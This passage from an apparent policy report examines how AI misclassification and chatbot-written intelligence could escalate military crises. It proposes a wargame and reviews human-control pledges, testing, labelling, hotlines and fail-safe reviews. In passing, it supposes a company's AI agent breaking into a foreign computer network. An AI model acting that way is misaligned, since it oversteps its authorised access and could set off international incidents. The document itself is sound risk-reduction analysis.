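| Group | What Red's launchers are doing | What Blue's software reports |
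|---|---|---|
| A | Exercise | Exercise |
| B | Exercise | Dispersal for war |
| C | Dispersal for war | Dispersal for war |

Red has acted the same way in groups A and B up to that point, so any later difference between them comes from the false label. Groups B and C receive the same report, so comparing them shows whether Blue can tell a false alarm from a real one. To give Blue a fair chance to do so, the organisers would let it order a second satellite pass, which takes a turn, or call Red on a hotline.

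The briefing can truthfully tell Blue that one departure in ten is a real dispersal, and that the software flags nine of every ten real dispersals and one of every ten exercises. Of 100 departures, it would therefore flag nine of the ten real dispersals and nine of the 90 exercises, so an alarm is 50 per cent likely to be real. The organisers make groups B and C the same size, so half of the alarms in the experiment are real too. The screen would show a score of 90 per cent in some games, as software trained on equal numbers of real dispersals and exercises would report, and the corrected figure of 50 per cent in others.

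The organisers would then record what happened at each step:

- **Noticing.** Each Blue player privately writes down the chance that Red is preparing to attack, before and after the report. The organisers compare the answers with 50 per cent and record whether Blue checked before acting.
- **Answering.** Red's players write down what Blue did and why they think Blue did it, and then choose a response.
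- **Amplifying.** Three turns later, the organisers compare both sides' alert levels in groups A and B.

In half of the games, a human analyst would summarize the software's report, and in the other half a language model would. This would show whether doubts are left out more often when a machine writes the summary, as they may have been in the report on the Chinese ship. Some games should contain no alarm, because players who guess that the experiment is about false alarms will be unusually suspicious.

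The main obstacle is the number of players needed. If Blue raised its alert in 30 per cent of group A games and 70 per cent of group B games, about 25 games in each group would give a good chance of detecting the difference. That would take 750 players across all three groups. Shooting would be rarer. If it broke out in 20 per cent of group A games and 40 per cent of group B games, the organisers would need about 80 games in each group and 2,400 players, more than ten times as many as Lamparth and colleagues recruited. Testing the two scores and the two kinds of messenger separately would require even more players.

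Language models could reduce the cost if they played every version thousands of times and people played only a few versions. The organisers would publish the models' results before the human games began. If those results matched how people responded to false labels in the versions that both played, the models' results in the other versions would deserve some trust. The models would also have to give similar results when the organisers reworded the prompts, because otherwise the results would mostly reflect the wording.

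Red's written explanations would probably be the most valuable result. The Red players in group B know that their launchers are only on exercise, and they see Blue raise its alert anyway. If most of them write that Blue has misread the exercise, a hotline call might end the crisis, but they may not believe the call if most write that Blue is using the exercise as a pretext to prepare an attack.

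## Rules and proposals to stop a misclassification from escalating

Governments set up hotlines during the Cold War so that leaders could clear up a mistake before it led to war. They have since promised that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, and in 2026 the United States and China began to discuss AI as a source of incidents between them. Most of these promises cover the decision to launch or fire, but in the ship episode and the missile alarms the error came earlier, in the report given to the person making that decision.

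### What governments have promised

| Commitment | Central wording or idea | Legal weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Political pledge | The decision and, in principle, the assessment behind it |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Binding inside the Pentagon, which can rewrite it | The design, testing and use of weapons |
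| Seoul Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Nearly the same nuclear wording as in 2022 | Political pledge | The same as in 2022 |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political pledge | The decision |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards | Statute, but only a statement of policy | Weapons, orders and their execution |
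| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | A person must be involved in launching major military operations | Political understanding | The decision |

The 2022 statement is the broadest of these on nuclear weapons because it includes the word "informing". Software that reports a missile launch is plainly critical to informing a president, so a strict reading would require people to control the assessment as well as the order. But the three governments did not define involvement or list the actions they considered critical, so an officer who confirms a warning within seconds, based on a single fused picture, might count as involved. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, find broad agreement that people should stay in control of nuclear decisions, but no clear definition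 of which actions that includes.

The Biden–Xi statement covers less, because it only reserves the launch decision for a person. AI could still produce the entire warning assessment. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* calls the statement the first such agreement between the two countries, reached after months of reported Chinese reluctance to hold nuclear arms talks.

The American statute protects the functioning of weapons, the checks that an order really comes from the command authorities, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. These safeguards help prevent a launch that no president ordered, which would be accidental escalation, but they do little to stop a president from ordering a launch because of a false report. Congress can change the policy in any of its annual defence authorisation acts.

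Directive 3000.09 is more detailed than the others. It requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and, for many of them, review by senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a program that strikes back at a hacker's network. It also does not cover a chatbot that summarises intelligence, because a chatbot is not a weapon.

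REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI, has produced more detailed documents over time but lost the endorsement of the United States and China, the countries whose misclassifications would matter most. Both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the more specific Blueprint for Action at the Seoul summit in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

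Russia joined neither the 2022 statement nor the Biden–Xi one. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, its diplomats have accepted that people should keep control but insisted that each state choose how. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system that, by most accounts, allows a few officers in a bunker to launch the remaining missiles if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the leadership. Because the officers would still give the final command, Perimeter could satisfy a rule requiring human control of launches, but they would have almost no information except its sensor readings.

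China's leaders support human control in general terms. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese account of Xi Jinping's talks with President Trump in September 2026, according to which Xi said that AI "must be kept under human control". However, Su and colleagues point out that American officials include the systems for detecting and assessing an attack in the term "nuclear command, control and communications", whereas the Chinese term refers mainly to the software used in command and control. If both governments promised to keep people in charge of nuclear command, control and communications, Washington might think the promise covered early warning and Beijing might not.

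### The understandings of 2026

Nuclear arms control has been breaking down. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites the expiry in February of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, and a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that ended in May without consensus. It also notes that governments readily disown the idea of an algorithm that launches missiles by itself, but have still not formally renounced one.

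Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He first said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the start of a campaign. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

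Both versions would have allowed the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, because people made every decision in it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that human control means little if the people in charge rely on AI-generated assessments, or have so little time that they must.

### Testing and labelling the assessment

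The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a February meeting of more than 60 specialists from government, industry and research. Its options for policymakers include a testing regime built for AI in nuclear-related systems. Testers would examine the software's reliability, how an opponent could make it fail, and how well people and software perform together, including any automation bias.

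To show with 95 per cent confidence that a classifier raises fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 cases, such tests need about 30,000 independent cases without a single false alarm. Testers would have to repeat at least part of this work whenever developers updated the model, and the result would apply only to conditions like those tested. Feeding a crew deliberate errors and counting how many it caught would be cheaper and perhaps more useful. The Federation also found that policymakers often know too little about current models to write precise rules, while AI developers know too little about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems might fail there. A testing office would need both kinds of specialist, and both are scarce.

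The Federation's second proposal is to use AI first where mistakes do less harm, such as maintenance, limited monitoring and searching for security flaws, and then to prevent "function creep" into more sensitive work. This is hard because the creep rarely involves a formal decision. For example, once a program has checked satellites for faults and worked well for two years, somebody will propose letting it rate the satellites' readings too.

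Labels on intelligence would apply at the reporting step. A useful label would be attached to each important claim and show whether a person or a model drew the inference, which sources support it, and whether anyone has confirmed it independently. A single notice at the top saying "AI assisted in preparing this report" would soon be useless because it would appear on nearly everything, including reports where the software only corrected spelling. In the ship episode, the sentence about the cargo would have needed the label.

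Confidence labels need more care than source labels. An analyst should not copy a chatbot's stated confidence into a report unless testers have compared such statements with outcomes. Otherwise, the analyst can enter "not tested." The main drawbacks are the time labeling takes and the temptation to fill in labels without checking anything. Software could reduce both by automatically recording which documents the model read.

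The same people should report the errors they catch. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, usually with some protection from penalties. A military version would collect false identifications from every command. If each of 20 commands had one serious error a year, most officers would see an isolated case, but a central office could compare all 20 and perhaps find a common cause. CNN's sources said that errors like the one about the ship had happened before, which such an office ought to have known. The obstacles are secrecy and fear for one's career, because a commander who reports that a chatbot nearly caused an international incident also reveals that a unit believed it.

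### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and regular examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to minimise the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led one for the United States in the early 1990s. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out reviews that take account of AI. It warns that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately.

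Reviewers might start by tracing each piece of information that reaches a leader during an alert and marking every point where a model has filtered, ranked or summarised it. They would look for warnings that seem independent but pass through the same model. They would also check systems outside nuclear forces, because an ordinary targeting program might list a launcher as a target without anyone checking whether it could belong to a nuclear unit.

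Each country can review its own systems without a treaty and keep the findings secret, which makes this one of the few measures that China, Russia and the United States could all adopt without trusting one another. Secrecy also limits the benefit, because a rival gains little reassurance from results it never sees. Governments could announce that they had completed a review and describe the method in general terms. Making the review independent is also difficult, because the reviewers need access to some of the country's most closely held secrets and enough standing to tell its commanders that they are wrong.

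### Rules for encounters

Ships and aircraft of rival states have collided, chased each other and staged mock attacks for decades. In 1972, after a series of dangerous encounters, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to keep clear of one another, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit the size of the fleets or where they could sail, and each side could see for itself whether the other complied.

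Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, both specialists in military technology, proposed in 2021 that governments negotiate a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It might require drone vessels to carry a recognisable light or radio signal, keep a set distance from crewed ships, and turn away if they lost contact with their operators. These rules would make classification easier. A captain who saw a drone come closer than the agreed distance would have better reason to think something was wrong, and software programmed with the rules would be less likely to label an ordinary pass as an attack.

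Marking a drone as unmanned may encourage a rival to interfere with it, since the rival knows that nobody will die. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines and kept it for five days, something it would hardly have done to a crewed boat. An agreement would also have to define an incident between machines, and it is not obvious what would count as the equivalent of aiming a gun when software probes another ship's network. The United States and China have had written rules for encounters between their crewed ships and aircraft since 2014, though these are not binding and have not prevented close passes.

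### Notices and hotlines

Launch notification is a simple way to make missile tests less ambiguous. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile test, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. China and Russia signed their own notification agreement in 2009. Such notices suit events like China's July 2026 missile test in the Pacific, which Perry World House counts as its third there. They don't help with unannounced launches, and a government could disguise an attack by announcing a test first. Software should therefore treat a notice as evidence that a launch is a test, not as an instruction to ignore it. Notices can also fail to reach the people who need them. In 1995, Norway sent notice of a rocket launch, but the Russian radar crew that detected the rocket never received it.

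Sharing warning data would go further. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would compare missile warnings, but it never opened. A joint centre could have been very useful in an episode like the one in 1995, though each side would have learned some of what the other's sensors could detect.

Hotlines are used at the last step, when a rival is trying to interpret an act. In September 2026 the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this with the Chinese version, which refers to "AI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term. Neither quoted passage defines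 an incident, which could mean a company's agent breaking into a foreign computer, a drone straying over a border, or a false warning that has put bombers on alert. Officials in one capital might not think to call about something the other considered urgent.

The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree*), and to do so as soon as possible (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*). Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels (Newsroom America, 2026, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*). The Chinese defence ministry said the purpose was to avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation" (Global Times, 2026, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*). By mid-November, disagreements within the American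 administration were slowing talks on the memorandum, according to *South China Morning Post* sources cited in a Russian news report (Церковный, 2026, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*).

A hotline is useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Equipment is a smaller problem, but a war could destroy the ordinary links. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian research group, has a project called CATALINK to build a communications system for leaders that would survive a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the same institute, urges Washington and Beijing to form a habit of talking before a crisis. Officials who had already discussed small malfunctions with each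 other would have some basis for judging later explanations.

### Separating nuclear and conventional forces

Governments could also reduce the ambiguity by separating their nuclear forces from their conventional ones. China could give the DF-26 only conventional warheads, assign nuclear missions to a visibly different missile, and base the two missiles in separate places. Each side could send its nuclear orders over networks that no conventional unit uses. A classifier would then misread launchers less often, and an intruder in a logistics network would have no route to the nuclear forces.

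Separating nuclear from conventional forces is the most expensive measure because it requires more missiles, bases, satellites and people. It also gives up the flexibility of the DF-26, which can carry either type of warhead, and lets an attacker identify which launchers are nuclear. Smaller steps may be more realistic. China could stop swapping warheads in the field, and each country could order its planners to keep the other's early-warning satellites off conventional target lists unless a senior official approved.

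### How the measures would have worked

The table applies the main measures to two real errors and two recurring problems. "Catch" means the measure would probably have exposed the mistake before anyone acted, and "limit" means it would have reduced the harm afterwards.

| Measure | Chinese ship, 2026 | Soviet alarm, 1983 | Ambiguous missile unit | Ambiguous intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision on nuclear use | No: people made every decision | Limit: officers could doubt the alarm | Limit: only at the nuclear stage | Limit: only at the nuclear stage |
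| Tests of nuclear-related software | No: the chatbot would be outside their scope | Possibly catch: the sun's angle was predictable | Limit: would show that the labels are unreliable | Limit: would show that intent scores are unreliable |
| Source and confidence labels | Catch: recipients would have seen the chatbot's role | No: the system gave its own alarm the top rating | Limit: would show that the warhead is a guess | Limit: would separate access from purpose |
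| Incident reporting | Possibly catch, if someone had reported earlier errors | No, but it would help prevent a repeat | Little: nobody may learn of the error | Limit: if a company's agent is responsible |
| Fail-safe review | Unlikely: an ordinary intelligence report | Possibly catch, if reviewers studied the orbits | Limit: could change targeting orders | Limit: could isolate nuclear networks |
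| Agreement on autonomous incidents | No: the boarding party was human | No | No | No, unless it covers software agents |
| Launch notification | No | No: there was no launch | No, except for test firings | No |
| Hotline | Limit: mainly after a boarding | Little: an attacker would also deny it | Limit: could explain an alert or raid | Limit: but a denial proves little |
| Separate forces and networks | No | No | Catch: removes much of the ambiguity | Limit: protects nuclear command |

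The effect of several of these proposals depends on what they cover. Testing only nuclear-related systems would have missed the error about the ship because special operations analysts do not run nuclear systems, even though the report concerned nuclear components and China is a nuclear power. A rule based on the proposed action would work better. It would require a second source for any report that recommended using force against a nuclear-armed state, its ships or its networks, whatever software produced the report.

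During the 1983 Soviet false alarm, a call to Washington would have brought a truthful denial, but Soviet leaders would have expected the same denial from an attacker. The measures that could have helped were technical and had to be in place years earlier. After a network intrusion, governments usually have time to talk but few technical means of resolving the ambiguity. A communication channel between them would help most when the intruder was an AI agent that no government had sent, provided that the company responsible had already told its own government.

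### Objections and replies

Critics object that nobody can verify most of these rules. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a government could promise that a person reviews every warning and then remove the review with a software update. Letting foreign inspectors examine the software would expose weaknesses that their governments could exploit. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, cited by Perry World House, argue more generally that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to detect cheating can also help an enemy plan an attack.

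Perry World House replies that commercial AI is in some ways easier to govern than a secret weapons programme. Its standards and testing practices are already partly public, so an agreement can refer to them without revealing anything classified. This helps improve the quality of a model, but it doesn't settle whether an officer has the authority to doubt it. A more convincing reply is that many of the measures need no verification. A country that labels its intelligence honestly, tests its software and reviews its own networks gets most of the benefit even if its rival does none of this, because it is less likely to bomb the wrong target.

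Restraint may also give a faster rival an advantage. An air-defence crew facing low-flying missiles cannot wait for a second opinion. Su and colleagues add that fear of missing a real attack may drive governments to automate more quickly. Chinese planners who worry about a precise, stealthy attack on their missiles might think a rule requiring slow confirmation favours the attacker.

One panelist at the Federation's meeting replied that delay is often useful, because diplomacy and other human channels take time, which gives governments a chance to calm down. This argument is strong for a boarding or an intrusion, where a five-minute delay matters little. It is weaker for missile defence, and governments could reasonably let defensive weapons fire faster than offensive ones. Waiting also depends, as Jervis argued, on having forces that can survive an attack.

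Another objection is that AI changes too fast for any agreement to stay relevant. Perry World House considers this overstated, since armies take years to absorb new technology and an agreement would govern what they actually use. That is probably right about weapons and warning systems, but the ship episode suggests it doesn't hold everywhere, because one analyst with a chatbot could bring a new capability into the intelligence system without any change in doctrine or training.

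Some ambiguity has deterrent value, as Kroenig and Massa argued about missiles that might be nuclear, and a government that benefits from it will not want to give it up. Most of the measures would preserve that ambiguity. China can test its warning software, answer hotline calls and give notice of launches without revealing which DF-26 missiles carry nuclear warheads. Only separating nuclear from conventional forces conflicts directly with deliberate ambiguity, which is one reason it is the least likely to be adopted.

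Review also takes time that analysts and crews do not have. If an agency produced 500 AI-assisted reports a day and a proper check took half an hour, checking them all would take 250 hours, or about 31 people working eight-hour shifts, who would soon start skimming. If only ten of the reports recommended force, checking those would take five hours. Missile warnings leave too little time for even one such check, so the checking has to be done in peacetime, when engineers can compare the software's past alarms with what happened and reviewers can find out whether two warnings share a model. During an alert, the officer on duty would then have to answer only one or two questions chosen in advance, such as whether a sensor with separate software also shows the missiles.
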